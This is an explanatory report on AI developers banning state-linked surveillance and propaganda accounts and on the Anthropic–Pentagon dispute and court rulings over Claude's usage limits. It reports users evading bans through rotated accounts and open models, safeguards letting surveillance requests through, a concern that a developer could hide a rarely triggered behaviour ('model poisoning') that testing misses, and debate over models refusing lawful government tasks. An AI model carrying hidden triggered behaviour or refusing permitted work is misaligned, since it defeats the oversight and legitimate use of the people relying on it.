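Anthropic banned 16 accounts belonging to two linked Iranian units. It has high confidence that they were associated with paramilitary domestic security bodies. Both built tools for a shared case-management system called Arman, where a person's file lists their national identity number, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts. One unit gave Claude the system's source code to build a web interface. Anthropic also found evidence that the units took orders from senior officials and vetted candidates for government posts. Together, these findings are better grounds for attribution than language or location.

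One unit, part of an organisation that claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year, used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets and identify 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. The other, based in Qom, built a Firefox extension that posed as a prayer-times tool and harvested people's identities from social networks. Claude refused explicit requests to profile people, but Anthropic admits that its safeguards let through many requests for surveillance software.

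Anthropic banned an Iran-linked account whose user had compiled information for targeting US naval forces. The user had also designed parts of a domestic surveillance platform that combined licence-plate recognition with the interception of mobile phone identifiers. Anthropic shared what it knew with government authorities.

Anthropic says that in June it banned an account that belonged to, or worked for, S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean firm, which seems to sell surveillance to governments. Its operators used Claude to sort social media users in Iran and the Gulf by location, demographic group and political leaning, and to write briefings in formal Arabic. Anthropic thinks the customers were probably in the Gulf. It caught the project at the pilot stage and found no evidence that anyone had used the later stages against real targets. Unlike the ban in Mali, this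 one may have come early enough to prevent some of the harm.

### What users do after a ban

The effect of a ban depends on what the user needed Claude for. The Chinese offices relied on it to write their daily reports, so they had to find another model or go back to doing the work by hand. The Malian consultant and the Qom unit used it to write software, which works without Claude. Anthropic cannot recall that code and has no licence to revoke.

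Users who need a replacement can switch to an open model, which they can download and run on their own machines without the developer seeing their prompts. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that the company had seen some actors move to open-source models when its safeguards or bans made Claude too troublesome, though Axios did not report how many. One Chinese military researcher whom Anthropic banned had already been running a self-hosted model alongside Claude.

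Replacing Claude may not be very hard. All the surveillance cases involved the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which are less powerful than Anthropic's newer Fable and Mythos. A security bureau that wants summaries of news articles does not need the best model. Recruiting informants in Syrian Arabic is more demanding, and a worse translation might give the recruiter away.

A banned user can also open another account. A person in rural Bangladesh who mass-produced fake political news, apparently without state backing, rotated through 29 Claude accounts to avoid detection and usage limits. A state agency with a budget could presumably do the same.

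Bans still have some value, because they delay these offices and stop them from using Anthropic's product. But the developer can then no longer observe the operation. If it waits before banning an account, it may learn who else is involved, but its model will keep writing dossiers about dissidents in the meantime.

### OpenAI's bans

OpenAI has banned accounts on similar evidence. The June 2025 edition of its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes ten cases. Some probably originated in China, and others were influence attempts "potentially linked" with Russia and Iran. By October 2025, OpenAI had also banned accounts that appeared connected to Chinese government entities. Some of these users had asked ChatGPT to write proposals for large systems to monitor social media. OpenAI judged that they seemed to be acting as individuals, not for their institutions, so this is weaker evidence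 of official adoption than the manual Anthropic found.

In February 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had banned a user associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user had asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and it refused. Later the user asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the police had launched the campaign without ChatGPT. The reports also described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally installed AI models, especially Chinese ones. This is some of the clearest public evidence that a refusal may not stop a well-funded agency.

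Internal reports that users write with ChatGPT's help have become an important source for OpenAI. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes users who ran fake American and Chinese immigrant personas and had ChatGPT polish reports that revealed how they tried to avoid detection. But employees may exaggerate to their superiors. A developer can confirm that a user typed a claim of success, but needs other evidence to determine whether it is true.

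On 8 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed a Russian operation in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. The operators wrote in Russian, used VPNs and appeared to be based in Russia. They secretly controlled a research centre in Latin America whose local staff seem not to have known who employed them. They also claimed to have impersonated education officials in Peru and persuaded schools to hold events featuring a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI found matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press but warned that the operators had also taken credit for events they had nothing to do with.

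The Iranian operation disclosed the same day used seven invented journalists to place almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the accounts mostly used Persian prompts and appeared to originate in Iran. OpenAI thought the activity looked like the work of a firm for hire, which it could not identify. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) presents the two operations as an example of "state actors" exploiting AI, a stronger claim than OpenAI made.

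OpenAI is often more reluctant than Anthropic to name an organisation. In 2025 it found Korean-language users whose behaviour matched what researchers know about North Korean hackers, but said it could not attribute the activity. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) used only the phrase "originating in Russia" to describe accounts that promoted a supposed expert institute in Israel. Anthropic has named Mali's ANSE, three Iranian propaganda institutions and several private companies.

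The difference may partly reflect the evidence each company had. Both found possible links to Politology, a Russian influence network that grew out of the Wagner mercenary group. Anthropic linked its user in the Central African Republic to the network after All Eyes on Wagner independently confirmed the identities of people involved. OpenAI did not make a firm attribution. The Latin American operators it found had asked ChatGPT about Politology and claimed credit for some of the network's earlier activities, which suggests a connection but could also be imitation or boasting.

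Anthropic is also more open than OpenAI about its failures, admitting that in one of the Chinese police cases, Claude complied across many sessions without any safeguard intervening. OpenAI stressed in its October 2025 report that its models had consistently refused openly malicious requests from hackers, but acknowledged that they had helped the same users with requests that looked more innocent.

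### What outsiders can check

Only the developer holds the full conversations and account records, so outsiders can rarely check an attribution directly. Propaganda is easier to check than a dossier on a Tibetan monk, because propaganda has to appear in public and the dossier stays inside a government office. NPR identified two of the websites that carried the Iranian articles, and anyone could then read them.

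Independent evidence is occasionally available. Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, reports that in July 2026 All Eyes on Wagner found invoices for ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions tied to a Politology coordinator in the Central African Republic. The invoices support the claim that the network paid for both products, but do not link the network to the Latin American operation. For S2T, Anthropic could cite a company brochure that Forbidden Stories had found in leaked Colombian military files and described in 2023. The brochure listed similar capabilities, but it does not show who was behind the Claude account.

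Nothing comparable supports Anthropic's attribution in Mali. The detail in its account makes it unlikely that Anthropic invented the case, but it could still have mistaken a contractor's sales pitch for a government programme. An independent researcher with confidential access to a sample of the conversations could test Anthropic's conclusions without exposing the people named in the conversations.

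Outsiders also cannot tell how the companies choose which cases to investigate and publish. None of Anthropic's surveillance cases concerns an American or European agency. However, Anthropic linked one of its propaganda cases with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates, an American partner, so its cases are not limited to adversaries of the United States.

### Bans without a contract to break

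These users mostly had ordinary accounts, some of them free, and no negotiated government contract, so a developer could ban them without notice, a hearing or anyone's agreement. A warning would mainly have given them time to copy their work and open new accounts, much as Unit 8200 seems to have moved its recordings before Microsoft acted. Wrongly banning a user also usually does less harm than wrongly cutting off an army. But a scholar who translates Chinese police documents could look suspicious and would have reason to want a chance to explain.

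It is unclear whether a developer has ever treated a contracted agency the same way. None of these bans is known to have involved one, and a company could settle such a case privately. Anthropic's conflict with the US military was about limits on future use, not a ban based on usage records. The closest case is Microsoft's, which cut off some services to the Israeli defence ministry, but Microsoft gave notice and never read the ministry's files.

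An agency with a contract can insist on notice and a chance to fix the problem, and its lawyers can dispute what counts as misuse. The agency may also pay enough to make the developer hesitate to suspend it. Anthropic's quick bans show that the company will act against a state-linked user when it can read the conversations and has little revenue at stake.

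## Use limits set in advance: Anthropic and the Pentagon

In the earlier cases, a supplier suspected misuse and had to decide whether to cut off a government. Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department was instead about what the department might do with Claude in future. Anthropic did not accuse the department of misusing the model, and the government moved to cut off the supplier. In early 2026 President Donald Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon, which his administration calls the Department of War, declared the company a supply-chain risk. One federal court has since ruled against the government and another in its favour.

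### What the Pentagon had agreed to

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through Anthropic's partners. Much of this history comes from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California relied mainly on facts that neither side disputed.

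Anthropic gave the military more freedom than it gave ordinary customers. By January 2026 its usage policy for the Pentagon permitted foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. But the policy had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which Claude might identify a target, decide that it met the criteria for attack and launch the strike on its own.

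These limits did not worry the Pentagon at first. It gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The government's records contain no supply-chain concerns about the company before March 2026.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put language like "all lawful uses" into every AI contract, not only Anthropic's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, exchanged emails and draft clauses from December to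 early March.

### A question about Venezuela

US forces carried out an operation in Venezuela in January, during these talks. *When the Court Said Orwellian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a report in Foreign Policy that the military used Claude there through the software company Palantir. According to the post, a later incident involving an Anthropic employee escalated the dispute.

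Lin's order seems to describe the same incident, though it names neither Venezuela nor Palantir. Michael said that an Anthropic executive had talked to one of the Pentagon's software vendors and questioned Claude's use in an operation. Lin could not tell from the government's evidence whether the executive was asking about Claude's abilities, the law or morality. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use. Before the department took any action against Anthropic, Amodei told it that the company had no objection.

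In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, later took a more serious view of what appears to be the same exchange. Judge Gregory Katsas called it a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an operation still under way. He wrote that the dispute left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

Under the UN Guiding Principles, a supplier should find out how its customers use its products, so the executive's question was not improper in itself. But an official who heard about it second-hand during an operation could reasonably wonder whether the company would object next time. Neither ruling establishes what Claude did in Venezuela or whether its use came close to either limit.

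### The ultimatum and the blacklist

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that the department had many other vendors and none had raised such concerns. He said that if Anthropic did not accept all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

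Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted. The next afternoon Trump and Hegseth responded on social media, and within a week the government had taken three measures:

1. **A ban across the federal government.** Trump ordered every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. As Lin observed in the *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, this would stop even the National Endowment for the Arts from designing its website with Claude.
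2. **A boycott by military contractors.** Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. A company whose customer service chatbot ran on Claude would have had to choose between the chatbot and its defence contracts.
3. **The formal designations.** On 3 March Hegseth signed determinations that Anthropic's products posed a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon's chief information officer then told staff to remove them within 180 days.

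Agencies started complying with Trump's order within hours. The State Department told staff to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the consequences of working with it. Anthropic estimated that the measures, if they stood, could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue.

Michael was still negotiating. On 4 March, two days after he wrote the memorandum justifying the designations, he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

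### Does a supplier's limit amount to a veto?

The government's main argument is that a private company should not be able to overrule lawful military decisions. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that operational control belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company", as CGTN (2026) reported. Congress and the courts already limit what the armed forces may do. A supplier that adds its own limits gains influence over national defence without being elected or seeing the classified information behind a decision.

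The limits are also hard to apply in practice, because "mass surveillance" has no sharp boundary and a commander can't stop to argue with a supplier's lawyers about it. Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department that it would have to call the company in real time for permission to go beyond one of its limits. If so, Anthropic presumably meant these exceptions to make its rules more flexible, but approving them would have meant deciding on individual operations. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions.

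An early analysis in the legal publication Lawfare found serious legal problems with what Trump and Hegseth had done, but accepted that Claude posed "some concerning vendor reliability issues" from the government's point of view.

Anthropic's argument rests partly on what Claude can do. Amodei told Michael that the model could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. Anthropic also thought that Claude, if used for domestic surveillance, could gather more information about Americans than the user intended. The developer has seen how its model fails in testing, so its warnings deserve weight even when the customer knows far more about war.

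The company also argues that it can decline to sell something. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies", makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. This is the best answer to the charge that the company is claiming a veto, because a customer that can buy elsewhere can still do what the supplier refuses to support. It would be weaker if no other model were good enough, or if every developer imposed the same limits. Hegseth's remark about other vendors suggests that neither was true.

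Anthropic's two limits are not equally easy to defend. Its objection to autonomous weapons is mostly technical and could disappear as models improve. Its objection to surveillance is more political, since Amodei argued that AI makes possible things that "existing law was not written to address". Congress normally decides whether to change the law, but until it acts, a company has no obvious duty to supply tools for whatever the old law allows.

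The Pentagon has said that it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the limits would have barely restricted it in practice, and it was mainly defending the principle that it decides how to use the technology. Anthropic still had reason to want a written commitment, since later officials might have other intentions.

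The veto argument is a good reason for the Pentagon not to buy Claude on Anthropic's terms, but it is not a reason to make defence contractors stop using it.

### Two statutes and two courts

The government designated Anthropic under two statutes, and challenges to them go to different courts.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 measure for the Pentagon's national security systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
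| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Notice to the supplier | The statute does not require it in advance | Required in advance, unless an urgent national security interest justifies a delay |
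| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Unlawful (27 August 2026) | Upheld by two votes to one (25 September 2026) |

On 26 March, Lin temporarily blocked all three government measures, except for the designation under section 4713, which was outside her jurisdiction. The administration then removed the labels so that government employees and contractors could keep using Claude, according to PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*. But on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under section 4713. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026) reported that the court did agree the case needed a quick decision.

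In court the government described its measures as much narrower than Hegseth had. The Justice Department told Lin that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. Under the section 3252 designation, they could even use it as a general tool to write software for a national security system, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. The government eventually conceded that no statute authorised the boycott Hegseth had announced. He had not withdrawn it when Lin ruled in August.

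### The California ruling

On 27 August Lin held that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Anthropic first had to show that its public criticism was a substantial motive for the measures. The government then had to show that it would have taken the same measures without the criticism.

Lin relied on the government's own statements to determine its motive. Trump had called Anthropic's staff "Leftwing nut jobs", and Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael's memorandum, the only analysis behind the designation, listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the company's risk level had risen. Lin also thought the government's conduct was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage, since Hegseth had considered forcing Anthropic to keep supplying Claude and Michael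 had kept negotiating. In April, White House officials discussed working with the company on its new model, Mythos.

The government replied that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without punishment, and that officials acted only when the company refused the contract term. The order of events partly supports this argument. Hegseth threatened the designation on 24 February, two days before Amodei's public refusal, and made it conditional on the contract. But newspapers had reported the dispute by then, and Amodei had published a long essay on surveillance and autonomous weapons in January. Lin noted that nobody in government had described Anthropic as a supply-chain risk before the dispute became public.

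She also ruled that the government had denied Anthropic due process. The government had damaged the company's reputation and taken away its right to compete for federal work, so it had to give Anthropic notice and a chance to reply first unless the matter was urgent, and she found no evidence that it was. The government had relied on a mistaken idea of how Claude works, which Anthropic could easily have corrected.

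The designation also failed under section 3252 itself. Lin read the statute as covering secret sabotage by hostile parties, not a company that openly insists on contract terms. The Pentagon had not followed the required procedure either. Hegseth had to determine that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available and explain to Congress which ones he had considered, but his letters did not discuss them. The department's rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time. He finished it one business day after Hegseth had publicly ordered the designation.

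However, Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers. She also stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another AI supplier and to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully.

### Could Anthropic change a model the military was already using?

Michael warned in his memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude, or alter its behaviour, during a military operation if the company thought someone had crossed its red lines. On 17 March he told the court that Anthropic's leaders were "reasonably likely" to do so.

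Anthropic answered with statements from its chief science officer and its head of public sector work. They said a deployed Claude model is static, so it does not learn or drift. Once Anthropic has supplied the model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it cannot "access, alter, or shut down" the model or read what soldiers type into it. Anthropic also cannot send an update the way a software company does. It has to train a new model, and the Pentagon then decides whether to replace the old one.

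The government did not challenge this evidence. By 24 March Michael had stopped mentioning interference during an operation and wrote only about future updates. The government later told Lin that Anthropic's real-time access was "not DoW's true concern".

The Pentagon's remaining technical worry was that Anthropic might hide something harmful in a new model before delivery, which its lawyers called "model poisoning". The Pentagon and outside cloud providers, not Anthropic, test each new model before approving it, using prompts that resemble real tasks. The Pentagon had also begun auditing the Anthropic technology it already had, and it did not claim to have found any tampering.

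Testing does not remove the worry entirely, because testers can only try the prompts they think of, and a developer that wanted to hide a behaviour could make it appear only in rare conditions. This is true of any developer whose models the Pentagon cannot fully inspect, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models. Anthropic differed from other developers in that officials said they no longer trusted it. Lin concluded that they distrusted it largely because it had criticised them in public.

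### Why the appeals court saw a security risk

The D.C. Circuit majority upheld the other designation on a ground that did not depend on remote access or sabotage. Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, pointed out that Anthropic openly trains Claude not to do certain things. The company has disabled Claude's help with biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons. It also trains the model to follow a "constitution", a set of principles that includes respect for privacy and political freedom.

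A restriction trained into a model keeps working after delivery, even if Anthropic does nothing further to the model. Katsas wrote that such restrictions had stopped Claude "on more than one occasion" from doing what government users asked. In Katsas's view, these incidents and the confusion over the overseas operation gave the Pentagon "ample support" for finding a national security risk.

The wording of section 4713 made this conclusion easier to reach. The statute covers "any person", so the Pentagon did not have to treat Anthropic as an enemy. It also covers anyone who may "otherwise manipulate" a product's design or operation so as to deny or disrupt its use. A developer that trains its model to refuse a task fits this definition if "manipulate" includes shaping a product openly and for honest reasons, but Anthropic does not fit it if the word means something closer to the sabotage and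 malicious functions listed just before it. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling and argues that Congress had described different threats when it passed the law.

The factual support looks thinner than "ample". Lin discussed one example of refusals. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude turned down some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The Pentagon used a different version, Claude Gov. Anthropic said it had received only positive feedback from government customers on Claude's performance, apart from the argument over usage limits. The two disputed limits were only contract terms, and Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them on the Pentagon's systems.

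Still, the majority identified a real problem for a military buyer. Unlike an ordinary weapon, an AI model might refuse a lawful order because its maker disapproves, and nobody can fully predict when. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, argued in court that if the model did not meet the government's needs, the government could just not buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

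Dunbar's argument is stronger for direct purchases than for indirect ones. A contractor could build Claude into a military system, and the Pentagon argued that its ordinary purchasing powers would not deal adequately with Anthropic as a subcontractor. Lin doubted this, because existing rules restrict subcontracts with excluded companies and Michael's memorandum had not mentioned the issue. The Pentagon could also have banned Claude in the relevant contracts without calling Anthropic a security risk.

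Katsas also rejected the constitutional claims. He wrote that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic because it refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because it favoured more regulation of AI. On due process, he held that the department promptly told the company of the exclusion and the reasons for it, then gave it a fair chance to respond. Anthropic received the notice on 4 March, a day after the decision. But Anthropic (2026) says in its appeal brief that it received the determination on 19 March, more than two weeks after Hegseth signed it.

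The two rulings can be reconciled on the statutes, because "any person" covers more than "an adversary", but they are much harder to reconcile on free speech. Both judges assessed decisions Hegseth made on the same day about the same company. Lin concluded that he was punishing the company for criticism, while Katsas concluded that he was responding to its refusal of a contract. Hegseth could have had both motives. If so, the free speech question depends on whether he would have gone as far against a company that had refused quietly.

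### The dissent and the request for a rehearing

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. According to the case summary *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon, 2026), her dissent depended on the definition of a supply-chain risk. The summary states that she argued Anthropic met the definition, but this must be a mistake, since that was the majority's position.

On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the majority had given the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argued that Hegseth had skipped the advance notice Congress required, and that the decision conflicted with Lin's.

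"Unchecked" is somewhat strong, since the statute still requires a written determination and allows an appeal. But the ruling could affect many companies other than Anthropic. Every major AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and under the majority's reasoning, any of these refusals could count toward a finding of risk if it interfered with government work. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors now face more uncertainty about what counts as a supply-chain risk. A developer that wants military contracts may decide to remove such restrictions, or at least avoid arguing about them in public.

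The court had not decided on the request by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. In August, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal in the California case.

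Unless the D.C. Circuit changes its decision, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' work on those systems. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business with the rest of the government, and with military contractors for their other operations.

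## Laws and contracts that forbid a cut-off or force one

If Anthropic had accepted an "all lawful uses" term, it would have had no usage rules of its own to enforce against the Pentagon. Israel had reportedly obtained a stronger promise from Google and Amazon in 2021. Governments have also pressed suppliers to cut customers off, by penalising companies that sell to abusive ones. In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to switch off two of its models for everyone.

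### Israel's contract with Google and Amazon

In 2021 Google and Amazon signed a $1.2 billion contract, known as Project Nimbus, to supply cloud computing and AI to Israel's government agencies, security services and military units. The contract runs for seven years and can be extended. In October 2025 The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation based on leaked Israeli finance ministry documents, including a final version of the contract. The Wire's *No restrictions and a secret wink*, which reprints +972's article, describes a clause that bars the two companies from restricting how Israel uses their products, even if Israel breaks their terms of service or the companies later change their policies. A company that cut Israel off anyway would face a lawsuit and heavy financial penalties.

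According to a finance ministry analysis, the contract lets Israel "make use of any service" as long as it does not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology. Israel may also store any data it wants. These limits protect the companies' intellectual property, but they protect the people whose data Israel stores only as far as Israeli law does. AWS's standard agreement, by contrast, lets AWS suspend a customer that breaks its terms.

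Israeli officials asked for these terms because they worried that human rights groups would sue in Europe, or that the companies, under pressure from employees and shareholders, would decide "that a certain customer is causing them damage" and stop selling to it. Google and Amazon reportedly won the contract over Microsoft partly because they accepted the conditions. Microsoft's separate contracts with Israel left it free to disable Unit 8200's subscriptions in 2025.

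The investigation also described a secret warning system for cases in which a foreign court orders a company to hand over Israeli data and forbids it to tell Israel. Within 24 hours of handing over the data, the company would pay Israel a sum in shekels that matched the foreign country's telephone code. For example, 1,000 shekels would mean the United States (+1), and 3,900 would mean Italy (+39). If the court order barred the company from signalling even which country was involved, it would pay 100,000 shekels. Israel would learn from the payment that somebody was investigating, and perhaps have time to move other data. The officials acknowledged that this system "might collide" with American law.

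A Google spokesperson said it was "false" to imply that the company was involved in illegal activity, and that the terms of service and acceptable-use policy governing Nimbus had not changed. But Google would not say which of Israel's demands it had accepted. Its statement could be accurate if the policy formally applies but the contract overrides it whenever the two conflict. Amazon said it had no process for evading confidentiality orders, did not discuss customers without their consent and had no "visibility into their workloads". Neither company directly denied the reported bar on cut-offs. Israel's finance ministry denied that it compels companies to break the law, and confirmed only that both companies have "stringent contractual obligations".

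The reporters saw the contract, so the evidence for the clause is fairly strong, but outsiders cannot check whether it has exceptions or how large the penalties are. The clause could not release Amazon and Google from a conflicting court order in the United States or Europe, so they would have to choose between obeying the court and keeping their contract. The digital rights group EFF wrote to both companies about Nimbus in late 2024. It says Amazon ignored its letters, while Google kept promising answers but took no meaningful action.

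### "Any lawful use" in American contracts

Hegseth's order of 9 January 2026 gave Pentagon procurement officials 180 days to put standard "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services. It also directed the department to use models free of supplier policies that might limit lawful military applications. The order instructs officials, so it binds a supplier only through a contract the supplier signs. Toh and Mullins (2026) write in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that the Pentagon has since signed deals with other AI companies, apparently on terms that give it more freedom to decide how its forces use the models.

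On 20 October, the Pentagon issued template contract language for AI to implement Trump's requirement that language models be truthful and ideologically neutral (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Officials can use it to demand documents from suppliers about how their models meet that requirement, but it was not written to govern cut-offs.

The civilian government briefly proposed written terms that went further. On 6 March, three days after Hegseth signed the determinations against Anthropic, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for agencies across the government, published a draft clause for AI purchases. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have given the government an "irrevocable" licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" until the contract ended. The system could not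 have refused a task because of the supplier's "discretionary policies", but suppliers would not have had to retrain a model or alter its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A developer could apparently have kept refusals trained into the model, but not a separate filter that enforced company policy.

The draft clause would also have overridden any conflicting commercial terms. The law firm Wilson Sonsini concluded that limits on lawful government use in a supplier's standard terms would probably have had no effect. An agency and a contractor could still have agreed to change the licence for a particular order, so a supplier with enough bargaining power might have restored its limits.

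A lawful-use term does not permit illegal surveillance. A supplier could argue that an agency had left the scope of its licence by breaking the law, but it would have to show this against the advice of the government's own lawyers. It might need a court ruling or an admission, the strongest evidence on the ladder, before it acted. The term also makes the supplier's protection of human rights depend on the customer's laws, which is a smaller concession in countries whose courts regularly stop unlawful surveillance.

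Another part of the draft would have made abuse harder to discover. It required "eyes off" handling of government data, including prompts and the model's answers. A supplier's staff could look at this data only when strictly necessary to provide the service or respond to incidents, and the government would be able to see each time they did. This rule is sensible for protecting citizens' tax or medical records. But Anthropic discovered the surveillance system in Mali by examining a user's conversations, and the draft would have largely prevented it from investigating a federal agency in the same way.

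Contractors objected to the draft, and in June GSA replaced it. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the revised clause dropped the licence to use a model for any lawful purpose and limited the government to the work described in the contract or order. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins warned in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026) that the revised clause would still impose substantial obligations on contractors.

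The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026, and a formal rulemaking is to follow. The clause still overrides a contractor's conflicting policies and terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). If GSA kept the narrower licence from June, a supplier's ban on, for example, profiling protesters would conflict with the clause only when an agency had ordered that kind of work. The final text also defines a category of records that are generated by the government's use of a model and reveal the government's non-public activities or methods. Anthropic identified surveillance accounts from records of this kind, so a supplier would need to check what the clause lets it do with such records before investigating an agency.

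### The American blacklist and the spyware order

The US government has been much less tolerant of foreign suppliers whose customers abuse their products. The Commerce Department keeps a trade blacklist called the Entity List. Anyone sending a listed company American goods, software or technology covered by export rules needs a licence, and the department's default is to refuse licences for NSO Group. The list doesn't stop Americans from buying a listed company's products, and it doesn't freeze the company's money as financial sanctions would.

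The US government can add a company to the Entity List if it has "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that the company's activities harm or threaten American security or foreign policy interests. This is a lower standard than proving misuse in court. The Commerce Department added NSO in November 2021 because foreign governments had used its spyware against officials, journalists, activists, academics and embassy workers. Four months earlier, NSO had published the number of customers it had dropped over abuse, but the rules give a supplier no automatic credit for such terminations.

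A committee of government departments adds companies to the list by majority vote but must agree unanimously to remove them. Sandvine got off the list within eight months by leaving dozens of countries. NSO was still on it in January 2026, although American investors had taken control of the company a few months before. That month NSO cited its involvement in the Pall Mall Process, a French and British initiative against the misuse of commercial hacking tools, as evidence of its commitment to responsible governance. Officials from both countries told The Record that they had not invited NSO to take part. A British official added that answering a public consultation does not make a company a responsible actor.

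A separate rule gives suppliers a reason to cut off abusive customers. President Joe Biden's executive order of March 2023 prohibits federal agencies from using commercial spyware that poses significant security risks to the US government or significant risks of improper use by foreign governments. One sign of the second risk is that a foreign government has used the vendor's products to intimidate activists or journalists. Before rejecting a product, an agency must consider whether the vendor knew or should have known about the risk and whether the vendor took appropriate measures to remove it, such as "canceling relevant licensing agreements or contracts", taking verifiable action to prevent further abuse, or cooperating with the US government against such abuse.

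A spyware company that wants American business has a reason to drop an abusive customer and make sure the US government knows. Paragon's contract with the immigration agency ICE was on hold in June 2025, when Paragon announced that it had ended its relationship with Italy. ICE lifted the hold at the end of August. The break with Italy may have helped, but ICE has not said that it did. The incentive could also lead a company to publicly drop a customer before establishing what happened.

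When Trump returned to office in January 2025, he revoked dozens of Biden's orders but not the one on spyware. The order has no expiry date, but a president can revoke it at any time. It covers only federal agencies, so it does not bind state or city police. Agency heads can waive the prohibition for up to a year in extraordinary circumstances.

### The EU's export rules

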